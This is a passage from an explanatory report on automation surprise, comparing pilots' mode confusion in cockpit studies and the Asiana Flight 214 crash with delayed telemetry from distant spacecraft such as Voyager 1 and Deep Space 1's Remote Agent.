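# Automation surprise under signal delay, compared with mode confusion in the cockpit

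## Mode confusion, automation surprise and signal delay

An automation surprise occurs when an operator discovers that an automated system has acted, or failed to act, in a way they didn't expect. The phrase comes from research on airline cockpits, where flight computers can change what the aircraft does without a pilot touching anything. Pilots are aboard the aircraft, so they can feel it move, read the displays and take over by hand. Engineers who operate spacecraft beyond Earth orbit often learn of a surprise hours later, from radio messages about something the spacecraft has already finished doing. People who supervise AI agents have recently found themselves in a similar position. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as code, files and the web, and its supervisor may learn what it did only from its log, the stored record of its messages, reasoning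 text, tool calls and results.

### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a configuration of an automated system that determines how it behaves and how it responds to a given input. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define it as the system's "manner of behavior". They add that a component can be in only one of its modes at a time, but a complex machine has many components, so its status at any moment is the full list of their active modes.

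Mode awareness is an operator's ability to track which mode the automation is in and to anticipate what it will do next (Sarter and Woods, 1993, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). Mode confusion is believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another, and acting on that belief is a mode error. With simple devices, the confusion mattered only when the operator did something, such as pressing a button that did something else in the current mode. Newer automation can change modes by itself, for instance on reaching a preset altitude. Sarter and Woods point out that this also makes errors of omission possible, in which operators fail to step in because they do not know that anything has changed.

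Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give an everyday example from driving. On a rainy night, Degani was stuck in slow traffic and set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was still engaged. He lifted his foot to coast down the ramp towards a curve and a busy intersection. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control accelerated the car with a jolt, and he lost control of it as it sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

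Andre and Degani show that a driver who understands cruise control perfectly, but has no memory of pressing the "set" button, cannot tell from the controls how the car will respond when they lift their foot off the accelerator. The switches sit in the same positions whether the system is merely on, with no active set speed, or engaged with the driver overriding it. In the first case the car keeps slowing, and in the second it slows only to the set speed. On their account, predicting a machine takes an accurate model of its states and transitions, information about the events that trigger those transitions, and some way of keeping track of the current state. A spacecraft team may have an excellent model and still lack the other two for hours at a time.

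Mode confusion in the cockpit can be fatal. In Sarter and Woods's reading of the 1990 Airbus crash at Bangalore, a pilot selected a lower altitude when doing so also triggered OPEN DESCENT, a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft holds its speed by descending. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with idling engines.

### Surprise and startle

Andre and Degani call "automation surprises" a common but ill-defined phrase. Some of the vagueness comes from ordinary speech, which doesn't separate surprise from startle. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues distinguish surprise, a cognitive mismatch between new information and what a person expected, from startle, a bodily reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. An event that unfolds slowly can surprise someone without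 startling them, and a loud bang can startle someone who knew it was coming.

Startle and surprise also harm people in different ways. Startle causes a spike of stress, which can impair both thinking and fine motor control. Surprise occurs when events no longer fit a person's frame, the connected set of knowledge and procedures they use to interpret events. They then have to find a better frame before they can act sensibly, which takes effort and which people do badly under stress. In a simulator study by Landman and colleagues, pilots had more trouble following a stall-recovery procedure when the stall came unannounced.

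Engineers reading about an event that ended yesterday are probably fully surprised but hardly startled. They are better off than the pilot in one respect, because they can change frames calmly, with the help of colleagues and documents. But they have to rely on whatever evidence the spacecraft sent.

### Commanding and hearing from a distant spacecraft

The uplink is the radio traffic from Earth to the spacecraft, and the downlink is the traffic back. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) lists three functions of a ground station: sending commands, sending data and receiving telemetry, which is the measurements and messages a spacecraft sends about its own state. A spacecraft with little autonomy gets its commands as a detailed list in time order: turn to this attitude, take a set number of images, point the solar panels at the Sun, point at the ground station, send the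 data. It then carries out the list on its own. The ground and the spacecraft can exchange signals only during a contact, a scheduled period when an antenna on Earth and the spacecraft are both available.

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, describe how this works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the California centre that runs many of the agency's robotic missions. Most telemetry arrives as channels, each a series of values of one quantity over time, such as a temperature or the contents of a memory location. Event records are time-stamped messages about things that happened on board. Larger data products contain things like snapshots of memory. If a heater turned off, a channel would show its current falling to zero, and an event record might show that the software had commanded it. An engineer with only the channel could not tell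 a command from a broken wire. Ground software checks incoming data and raises an alarm if a value passes a limit, or if two activities overlap that never should.

Engineers also compare telemetry with a prediction, the ground's calculation of what the spacecraft should do. A prediction serves the same purpose as a pilot's expectation, but it is written down, so a surprise on the ground can appear as a gap between two plotted lines. The comparison is fairly easy when the spacecraft follows a fixed list, because there is usually one prediction for each quantity. It is harder with an onboard planner, software that turns goals into a schedule of activities. Many different schedules may then be consistent with what the ground asked for, and Castano and colleagues note that operators have to judge whether the one carried out was appropriate or anomalous.

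Even the simplest spacecraft can act on its own when something breaks, using fault protection, onboard software that detects problems and responds without waiting for the ground, for instance by switching to a backup part. Its strongest common response to a serious fault is safe mode, a minimal, stable configuration in which the spacecraft waits for instructions. Baker and Phillips rank spacecraft autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 0, the spacecraft switches to safe mode automatically and the ground decides everything else, so a spacecraft at any level can surprise the ground.

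### One-way light time

One-way light time is the time a radio signal takes to travel between the spacecraft and Earth. These are the figures for late 2026:

| Destination | One-way light time |
|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes |
| Neptune | about 4 hours |
| Pluto | about 5 hours |
| Voyager 2 | about 20 hours |
| Voyager 1 | 24 hours |

The Moon figure is an average from *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* (Greenwood, 2026), which also gives 8 minutes and 20 seconds as the time light takes to travel from the Sun to Earth. The Mars and Pluto figures follow from that time. Mars's distance from Earth ranges from 0.37 to 2.7 times the Earth–Sun distance, and Pluto is now about 35 times as far away as the Sun. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) gives four hours for Neptune.

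On 18 November 2026, Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, became the first spacecraft so far from Earth that a signal takes 24 hours to travel one way. At its present speed, that delay grows by about half an hour a year. Voyager 2 will reach the same distance in November 2035, according to Discover's *After 49 Years in Space, Voyager 1 Is One Light-Day From Earth* (2026). It recedes by a little over three Earth–Sun distances a year, so it must now be about 20 light-hours away.

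### Wiener's questions, asked late

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who studied the first generations of automated cockpits, summed up pilots' puzzlement in three questions. In Sarter and Woods's version, the first is about the automation's current behaviour, the second about the reason for it, and the third about its next action. Sarter and Woods add a fourth question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?", which is the only one about the past.

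Because of signal delay, the controllers of a distant spacecraft have to ask "what did it do?" and "why did it do that?" instead of "what is it doing?" and "why is it doing that?" In October 2026, NASA's Deep Space Network, which uses large antennas at three sites around the globe to communicate with distant spacecraft, picked up nothing from Voyager 1 at two scheduled contacts 24 hours apart. The signal came back a day later, before the team had sent any troubleshooting commands. By the end of the month, engineers had worked out that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had turned on, a swap that fault protection makes automatically, according to JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). The mission manager said it was the first time they had seen the spacecraft do something like this. The engineers knew part of what the spacecraft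 had done but not yet why, and they had not established that the thruster swap caused the silence.

This is a retrospective automation surprise, in which the operator learns of the action from records, when it is over or too late to stop. Bangalore fits this definition only in part, since the crew learned too late but did so from the aircraft around them.

Answering the two past-tense questions requires reconstruction, which means working out from incomplete records what an automated system did and why. Sometimes there is very little evidence. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) states that on 14 November the team learned that Voyager 1 had stopped sending science and engineering data. An antenna in Canberra could still pick up its carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries its data. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One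 Light-Day Milestone* explains that, if the carrier is arriving, the attitude-control computer must be keeping the spacecraft's antenna pointed at Earth and the transmitter must work. Suspicion therefore fell on a separate computer that collects and formats the data. Tangermann reports that NASA was still working on a diagnosis on 27 November, and that after a similar fault in November 2023 the team did not restore normal science operations until June 2024.

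Under signal delay, Wiener's third question, "what will it do next?", also covers the past. By the time telemetry reaches the ground, the spacecraft has already done some of what it was going to do next, so the team has to work out what has happened since the telemetry was sent and what state the spacecraft will be in when a command arrives. If *L* is the one-way light time and *G* is the time the team needs on the ground, a command based on telemetry sent at time *t* arrives at *t* + 2*L* + *G*. The team has to forecast the spacecraft's state across all of 2*L* + *G*, which is at least 48 hours for Voyager 1. Castano and colleagues count this forecasting among the hard parts of operating an autonomous spacecraft, because the onboard software may change that state in response to information the ground does not yet have. The delay also allows a new kind of mode error, in which a command is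 right for the mode shown in the telemetry but wrong for the mode the spacecraft is in when the command arrives, even though nobody misread anything.

### Response time and time to harm

Response time is the time from an onboard action to the arrival of the first corrective command from the ground. It is the sum of the wait for a contact (*W*), light time down, ground work and light time up.

*R* = *W* + *L* + *G* + *L*

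In an invented example, a Mars orbiter's software wrongly switches off a heater at noon. The next contact begins at 15:00, and the signal takes 20 minutes to reach Earth. The team needs two hours to notice the problem, diagnose it, and write and check a command, which it sends at 17:20 and which arrives at 17:40. The response time is 5 hours 40 minutes, of which light time accounts for 40 minutes, less than an eighth.

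The sum assumes that the team can transmit as soon as it is ready. If the contact has ended by then, the wait for the next one is included in *G*. This constrains Mars rover teams, who plan around the last available uplink of the day.

The ground can intervene after a surprise only if the response time is shorter than the time to harm (*H*), which is the time from the onboard action to the damage it leads to if nothing is done.

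*R* < *H*

Suppose the heater keeps a fuel line from freezing. If the line takes eight hours to freeze, the command arrives with 2 hours 20 minutes to spare. If it takes four, the line freezes before the command arrives, and it would do so even with no light time, because the response would still take five hours. A contact two hours earlier would have saved the line by cutting the response time to 3 hours 40 minutes. The same inequality applies in the cockpit. At Bangalore there was no light delay, but the crew had 10 seconds left, and an aircraft with its engines at idle needed longer than that to recover.

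Fault protection changes the other side of the inequality, the time until harm occurs. Safe mode does not speed up the ground's response, but it can delay the harm, and how long depends on where the spacecraft is. Castano and colleagues observe that a lander in trouble typically stops what it is doing, which gives the ground time to work on the problem. A spacecraft on a flyby cannot stop flying, so a slow response may mean losing the mission.

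Light time is one of several sources of delay, and often not the largest. Baker and Phillips list communication "time delays and time gaps" as separate reasons for giving spacecraft more autonomy. Landers on Mars often send their data through orbiters, so the data must wait until a relay is available. A narrow downlink can hold back the records that would explain a decision, perhaps permanently. For Voyager 1, light time does dominate, since the round trip alone takes two days. Operators could control satellites in Earth orbit nearly in real time, but some teams choose what Castano and colleagues call "lights out" operations, in which people do little monitoring unless there is an anomaly. A fault that trips no alarm on such a satellite could go unseen for a long time, even though the light time is a fraction of a second. Long delays can also occur without a radio link. If an AI agent deletes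 the wrong files at midnight and its supervisor opens the log at eight, *W* is eight hours.

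## Pilots and cockpit modes: simulator studies and Asiana Flight 214

Airline pilots face none of these delays, yet the automation still surprises them. In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods tried to find out how by questioning pilots, watching crews in training, and then putting twenty pilots through simulator scenarios designed to surprise them.

They studied the flight management system (FMS) of the Boeing 737-300, the computers that can fly the aircraft along a planned route. Pilots can type a whole flight path into a keyboard unit with many pages of data and leave the computers to follow it. Or they can use the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons, to set one target at a time, such as an altitude or a heading, and choose the mode used to reach it. These two methods interact, sometimes in ways that pilots don't expect. Pilots had at least five ways to change altitude alone.

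### What pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Wiener had already found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and that about 20% agreed there were modes and features they did not understand. The 737 pilots gave much the same ratings. Sarter and Woods also asked them to describe actual incidents, and these descriptions are more informative than the ratings.

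Many of these incidents involved vertical navigation, or VNAV, a mode in which the computer calculates the descent path. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent would begin, the aircraft did not descend, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time they worked out why, they had passed that point. They then started the descent, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

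Another 28 reports concerned uncommanded mode changes, which the automation makes by itself. Some happen when it reaches a target, but most of the reported ones happened because the automation was protecting the aircraft. Suppose a pilot selects vertical speed mode and asks for a steep climb. If holding that rate would take the airspeed out of its safe range, the FMS reverts to level change mode, which holds the speed and lets the climb rate vary. Because the rule is fixed, a pilot who knew it and was watching the airspeed could predict the switch. Otherwise, the pilot would see the climb rate change dramatically though nobody had touched anything, and the main clue to the reason would be a new label on a display.

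Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had run into problems were probably more likely to do so. The counts are therefore better evidence of the kinds of trouble pilots had than of how often they had it. The training observations are consistent with the survey. In fifteen simulator sessions, Sarter and Woods watched ten crews whose pilots were all moving to the 737-300 from other aircraft types. Nearly all the difficulties with basics, such as entering data, came in the early sessions. By the last sessions, the crews' errors and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, does during a normal takeoff but be unable to use that knowledge when a takeoff had to be abandoned. Psychologists call this inert knowledge.

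### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Fourteen of the twenty pilots in the simulator study flew the 737-300 in regular airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind. The other six, also airline pilots with thousands of hours, had nearly finished training on it. Each pilot flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a trainer for FMS operations. An instructor in the other seat acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control, and an observer behind them took notes and introduced failures.

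Sarter and Woods designed the flight around problems that pilots had reported in the survey and shown in training. Some probes were tasks, such as joining a radio course or coping with the loss of a signal. Others were questions, asked during quiet parts of the flight, about what the automation would do next or how the pilot would respond to an event.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse on the following probes.

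| Probe | Pilots who succeeded, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 |
| Name both of the important mode labels during the takeoff roll | 5 |
| Give the altitude below which go-around mode is available | 5 |
| Give all three ways out of approach mode | 3 |
| Explain how the FMS holds its speed in a VNAV Path descent | 9 |
| Explain how it does so in a VNAV Speed descent | 8 |

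In the aborted takeoff, the autothrottle drives the levers towards takeoff thrust until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls them back before then without disconnecting the autothrottle, they advance again. Sixteen pilots did not disconnect it. When the experimenters asked about it directly, three of the sixteen realised their mistake, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. One of the four who did disconnect it thought he was only following standard procedure.

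Approach mode steers the aircraft down two radio beams, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for height. The pilot may have to leave the mode quickly if traffic gets in the way. Seven pilots knew no way to do this. Another seven offered at least one method that would work and at least one that would not, such as pressing the approach button a second time. The paper's discussion gives the number who offered a method that would not work as fourteen. Pilots also had trouble entering the mode. Eight engaged it without first setting a lower altitude on the mode control panel, and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. A selected altitude that the pilot had forgotten about also mattered in the Asiana Flight 214 accident at San Francisco in 2013.

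The experimenters also cut off the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet, which makes the glideslope indicator disappear from the main display. Sarter and Woods did not time the pilots' reactions, but they observed that some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. They concluded that removing something from a screen is a poor way to show that something is wrong.

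They attribute most of these failures to weak feedback and incomplete mental models. Feedback is weak when the cockpit displays show what the automation is doing, but the pilot has to find the information on several of them, combine it and interpret it, often at the busiest time of the flight. A mental model is incomplete when the pilot's understanding of how the modes work and affect one another has gaps or errors. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The two causes reinforce each other, since a pilot who can't see clearly what the automation did has little chance to discover that their understanding of it is wrong. Pilots can also go for years without meeting the situation that would expose a gap, because they get by with a few familiar methods.

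In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro identifies much the same two causes and argues that they need different remedies, because training can improve a pilot's mental model but the pilot also has to find and interpret current information in flight.

The simulator study was good at finding gaps because every pilot faced situations that are rare in ordinary flying, but it can't show how often those gaps cause trouble. The pilots were twenty volunteers, and several probes asked what they would do, which may not match what they would have done with the aircraft moving and a colleague helping. Experience helped with some tasks. For instance, all six trainees had difficulty joining a radio course leading away from a beacon, compared with half of the experienced pilots. Experience seems to have helped much less on the hardest probes, as Sarter and Woods found major differences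 between the groups on only three tasks.

### How often it happens, and whether pilots can explain it

The best figures for ordinary flying come from De Boer and Hurts (2017), *Automation surprise*, which surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. The typical pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. In under 10% of the cases reviewed, the surprise led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. De Boer and Hurts estimated that each pilot had an event serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

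These numbers come from the memories of pilots who volunteered, so they leave out any surprise that a pilot forgot or never noticed. Still, they suggest that most cockpit surprises end harmlessly, which is easy to miss when reading accident reports.

An automation surprise can end well without the pilot finding out why it happened. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which the automation was working properly but did something its crew had not expected. Each pilot read short written accounts of three of the five events, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable.

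In the easiest scenario, an aircraft turned towards the localizer beam and flew straight through it. Of the 89 pilots who saw it, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. Pilots flying by hand can overshoot the beam in the same way, by approaching too fast or at too sharp an angle, so the problem is familiar to them.

About half of the pilots succeeded with two events that have no equivalent in manual flight. In one, the autopilot did not make a turn the pilot had selected just after takeoff, because the automation limits turns until the aircraft reaches a certain height (48% succeeded). In the other, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off, but it kept climbing because the autopilot was already in a capture mode and did not respond to the new setting (49%).

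The pilots did worst on questions about the internal workings of the flight management computer. Only 29% could explain why an aircraft failed to join the approach to a new runway after the crew had entered the change correctly. The change can leave a gap in the stored flight plan, and the computer may then keep the aircraft on its last heading. Only 21% could explain why a correctly programmed VNAV descent missed a required altitude. The explanation depends on calculations that the pilot does not see.

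The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those figures are head counts from its results table, and the 86 pilots were out of 178. The researchers also accepted explanations that named the right cause without showing how it produced the behaviour, so the share of pilots who fully understood the behaviour must be smaller.

Captains in the sample averaged nearly 11,000 flight hours and first officers about 2,400, yet rank, hours and the source of a pilot's automation training did not predict who could explain the events. A blank answer counted as wrong, and some pilots may not have flown the type of aircraft described, so some of the failures may reflect a lack of effort or relevant experience. But the questionnaire almost entirely removed one of the two causes found in the simulator study, because these pilots had no displays to misread and no aircraft to fly. They had a clear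 description of what had happened and time to think about it, as a ground controller might after a good downlink, and most still could not explain the harder events. Extra time helps someone with a sound model of the system much more than someone without one.

### Individual error or sensemaking

Researchers disagree about whether an automation surprise is best understood as a failure inside one person. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used answers from the Dutch survey to compare two accounts.

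Parasuraman and Manzey focus on individual cognition. When automation works well for a long time, pilots come to trust it too much, so they stop checking it as closely as they should and lose track of the situation. On this account, the remedy is to make people more resistant to complacency. Rankin, Woltjer and Field treat the crew and the aircraft as one system engaged in sensemaking, the continuous work of fitting what one observes to what one expects. Crews may pass over cues that don't fit their current frame until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore, and then they are surprised. On this view, giving crews practice with ambiguous and conflicting information makes more sense than warning them about complacency.

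De Boer and Dekker derived three contrasting predictions. If over-trust is the problem, a surprise should sharply reduce trust, but 59% of the 180 pilots who described a surprise reported no change, and only 9% reported a large reduction. If inattention is the problem, an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal the surprise, but 89% of pilots said they noticed it themselves. The third prediction is that over-trust and poor awareness should be the causes pilots name most often. Pilots named over-trust in 38 cases and a lack of situational awareness in 25, while 63% blamed a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker interpret "malfunction" as a sign that the pilots had not understood the system, because certified aircraft systems seldom break. They conclude that the sensemaking account fits on all three points.

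The survey results fit this account, but they could hardly have contradicted it. The survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours surprises they noticed themselves. A pilot who finds that their own input caused the surprise has no reason to trust the automation less, whichever account is right. The statistical tests show only that the answers were not spread evenly over the options, and neither account predicts an even spread.

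The percentages for causes are also hard to compare. The 63% is a share of the 180 events, but the paper gives the 38 cases of over-trust as 12%, a share of the 315 reasons that pilots listed. As a share of events, it would be 21%. The paper is unclear about which total it used for the 19% who cited a lack of knowledge about aircraft systems. If it used events, pilots named over-trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, and the third prediction depends on reinterpreting "malfunction". That reinterpretation is plausible, since Mauro and colleagues also say that these systems rarely malfunction, but it is an assumption about the most common answer in the survey.

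De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports, volunteers and flattering memories may have affected the results. Dekker's own books belong to the school of safety thinking that the paper supports. The sensemaking account may well be the better one, and it usefully covers surprises that people work out afterwards as well as ones they experience at the time, but the Dutch survey is weak evidence for it.

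### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains the accident largely by the difference between what the autothrottle was doing and what the crew thought it was doing.

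The weather was good, but the runway's glideslope beam was unavailable. The pilot flying, an experienced pilot training as a captain on the 777, had never made a visual approach without a glideslope outside a simulator. The pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot observed from behind. Air traffic control asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and by then the aircraft was well above the normal descent path.

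To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change speed (FLCH SPD), which takes the aircraft towards the altitude set on the mode control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. Accounts differ on the setting. *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (Gregor, 2013), which contains the cockpit transcript, records that the pilot flying briefed a go-around altitude of 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that he asked for 3,000 feet during the approach, but attributes the climb to an earlier setting of 1,800 feet. The same article puts the aircraft at 1,600 feet, so either setting would have made it climb.

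The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This dealt with the climb, but it also switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. He then pitched the nose down. With the autopilot disconnected too, only the pilots could keep the aircraft from getting too slow, and none of the three noticed the mode change. The pilot flying had responded manually to the unexpected climb without working out which mode had caused it, and his response set up a worse automation surprise.

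GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014) reports the airline's position that the pilots reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land safely. In the NTSB's view, the pilot flying had a faulty mental model of the automation and so unintentionally switched off automatic speed control.

The crew nearly restored the autothrottle's speed control by accident. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the NTSB's board meeting, describes an informal practice at Asiana involving the flight directors, which are steering guides on each pilot's display. For certain approaches, pilots would turn both off and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at once resets the autothrottle to its speed mode, which would have held 137 knots, the correct approach speed. The 777's operating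 and training manuals did not mention this reset. On Flight 214 the two switches were never off at the same time.

The following table gives the rest of the sequence. The NTSB's summary gives heights rather than clock times, so the first three times are estimates based on the aircraft's descent rate at 500 feet, which was 1,200 feet a minute. The last time comes from the NTSB's first briefing, as Flying's *Asiana 214 Crash* reported it. At 500 and 200 feet the crew had somewhat more time than estimated, because the aircraft was descending more slowly by the end.

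| Height | Seconds before impact | What the recorded data show | What the crew could perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 feet | about 80 | FLCH SPD selected, a climb begins, then idle thrust and HOLD | The climb; a mode label changing to HOLD |
| 500 feet | at least 25 | 137 knots and falling, engines idle, descending at 1,200 feet a minute | Correct speed and nearly correct path; idle levers and a fast descent |
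| About 200 feet | at least 10 | Below the descent path, speed still falling | Red lights beside the runway; low airspeed |
| 90 feet | about 7 | 110 knots | The monitoring pilot says "speed" and adds thrust |

At 500 feet, Asiana's procedures required the crew to check that the approach was stable and to abandon it if it was not. Nobody made the callouts due at that height. The airspeed was momentarily correct as it fell through the target value, and the lights beside the runway would have shown the aircraft only slightly high. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive. But the pilots could also see that the thrust levers were at idle and that the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. The NTSB concluded that these two signs should have been enough to show that the approach was unstable.

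The crew noticed that they were low and slow at about 200 feet, but began a go-around only below 100 feet. Even at the faster rate of descent, losing that 100 feet took about five seconds. The NTSB found that by then the aircraft could no longer climb away. Sources disagree about the last few seconds. AIN's *Asiana 214*, which reports on the board meeting, puts a low-speed alert about 11 seconds before impact. It says the monitoring pilot advanced the throttles at 7 seconds, just as the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, went off. Flying's preliminary figures, from within days of the crash, put the stick shaker at about 4 seconds and the call to go around at 1.5. On either timing, the warnings came too late to help. The low-speed alert was designed for cruise, where a crew has height to spare, and the NTSB recommended one that would account for altitude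 and engine response time.

The crew of Flight 214 had no light time and no wait for a contact to delay their response. The time to harm was more than a minute from the switch to HOLD, and for most of that minute, pushing the thrust levers forward would have prevented the crash. The crew spent almost all of their response time noticing the problem.

The NTSB's findings are compatible with both of the accounts that De Boer and Dekker compared. The NTSB lists the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed among the causes and attributes it to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, which is close to the individual account. Its contributing factors include Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, which did not adequately describe the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot and so made a mode error more likely. Asiana went further and argued that the autothrottle should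 have been designed to maintain airspeed even after the pilot put it in HOLD. The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, including 15 to the US aviation regulator, two to Boeing and four to Asiana.

The crew's surprise lasted seconds, but investigators spent months studying it. The aircraft's voice and flight data recorders both survived. Gregor describes how his group, which included people from Boeing, Asiana and the US regulator, matched radio transmissions that appeared on both recorders to align the voices with the data to within 0.2 seconds. The investigators could therefore put every mode change and every spoken word in order, which the pilots had no chance to do.

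Even so, the transcript opens with a warning against drawing conclusions from it alone. The recorders show when a mode changed and when someone spoke, but not where a pilot was looking. The pilot flying did not announce that he had selected FLCH SPD, and the monitoring pilot was dealing with the flaps at about that time. From this the NTSB infers that the monitoring pilot missed the new mode because his attention was "likely" on the flaps.

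## Deep Space 1, 1999: an onboard agent that stopped issuing commands

Unlike the investigators of Flight 214, who worked from recorders after the crash, NASA engineers in May 1999 had to work out what an automated system had done while it was still running, on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft 120 million kilometres away. NASA had launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. One was Remote Agent, software developed by JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center that planned the spacecraft's activities, carried them out and responded to faults without waiting for the ground. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for 29 hours from 17 May and for six more on 21 May. It surprised its developers three times.

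The light time was short for deep space. Rayman (1999), the mission's chief engineer, reported in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* on the first day that a signal took just over 13 minutes to reach the spacecraft and return, or about 6.7 minutes each way. He updated the figure as the spacecraft moved away. A later NASA page gives the distance only as more than 96.5 million kilometres, which on its own would suggest a one-way light time of 5.4 minutes.

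### Goals instead of timed commands

Engineers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. They often predict what it will do by running the list on a simulator first, according to *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* (Pell, Sawyer and colleagues). Controllers gave Remote Agent goals instead of a command list. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two for the flight: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position and course from pictures of asteroids, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. An ion engine pushes very gently but can run for weeks. Remote Agent had to work out the rest, using three main parts.

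The planner turned goals into a schedule. Its model of the spacecraft was a set of rules about which activities require or exclude others. For example, finding the spacecraft's position required pictures of asteroids. The planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, then scheduled the pictures and the turns needed to point the camera at each asteroid. Other rules kept it from scheduling pictures while the engine was running, or activities that together needed more power than the solar panels could supply. A finished plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

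The executive carried out the plan by breaking each activity into commands, sending them to the ordinary flight software and checking that they had worked. It treated a goal as a state to maintain, so if a device switched off when the plan required it to be on, the executive would issue commands to turn it back on. It used threads, separate strands of a program that take turns on the processor, to do several things at once. In the design that Pell and colleagues describe, a plan has a timeline for each aspect of the spacecraft that it controls, such as where the spacecraft is pointing, and the executive has a thread for each timeline.

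The diagnosis module, Livingstone, tracked the mode of each component by searching for the most likely set of modes that fitted both the executive's commands and the sensor readings. For example, if the executive commanded a switch to turn off but a sensor still measured a current of 0.3 amps, Livingstone would infer that the switch was still on and could recommend trying again. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan that allowed for the fault.

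Under this arrangement, the ground team could not predict the spacecraft's actions in the usual way, because the plan did not exist until the spacecraft had made it. Bernard and colleagues argued that engineers could still predict the agent's behaviour "within an envelope", as they do with fault protection. But they conceded that nobody yet had a method for characterising what the agent would do in novel situations, which made the limits of that envelope hard to define.

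The project therefore insisted that a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, be able to shut Remote Agent down and return control to the ordinary software. The developers also planned to start cautiously, with a 12-hour test in which the agent would carry out a plan made on the ground, before a six-day test with planning on board. In March 1999 the project limited the engine to about 12 hours of thrust and ruled out switching off the camera, so the developers compressed the six-day test into two days. On 6 May an unrelated anomaly put the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project also needed time to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July, so only one week remained for Remote Agent.

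The project decided to skip the 12-hour test. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, take this as strong evidence that the project had confidence in the software. The shortage of time seems at least as good an explanation. Remote Agent was therefore doing its own planning the first time it ran on the spacecraft.

### What the ground could see

Remote Agent sent an average of ten bits of telemetry a second about itself, mostly as event records. These covered events such as the planner finishing, an activity starting, or Livingstone diagnosing a valve as possibly stuck. They also included the messages that the agent's parts exchanged with each other and with the flight software. Each part also sent heartbeats, which are regular messages that show only that a program is still running.

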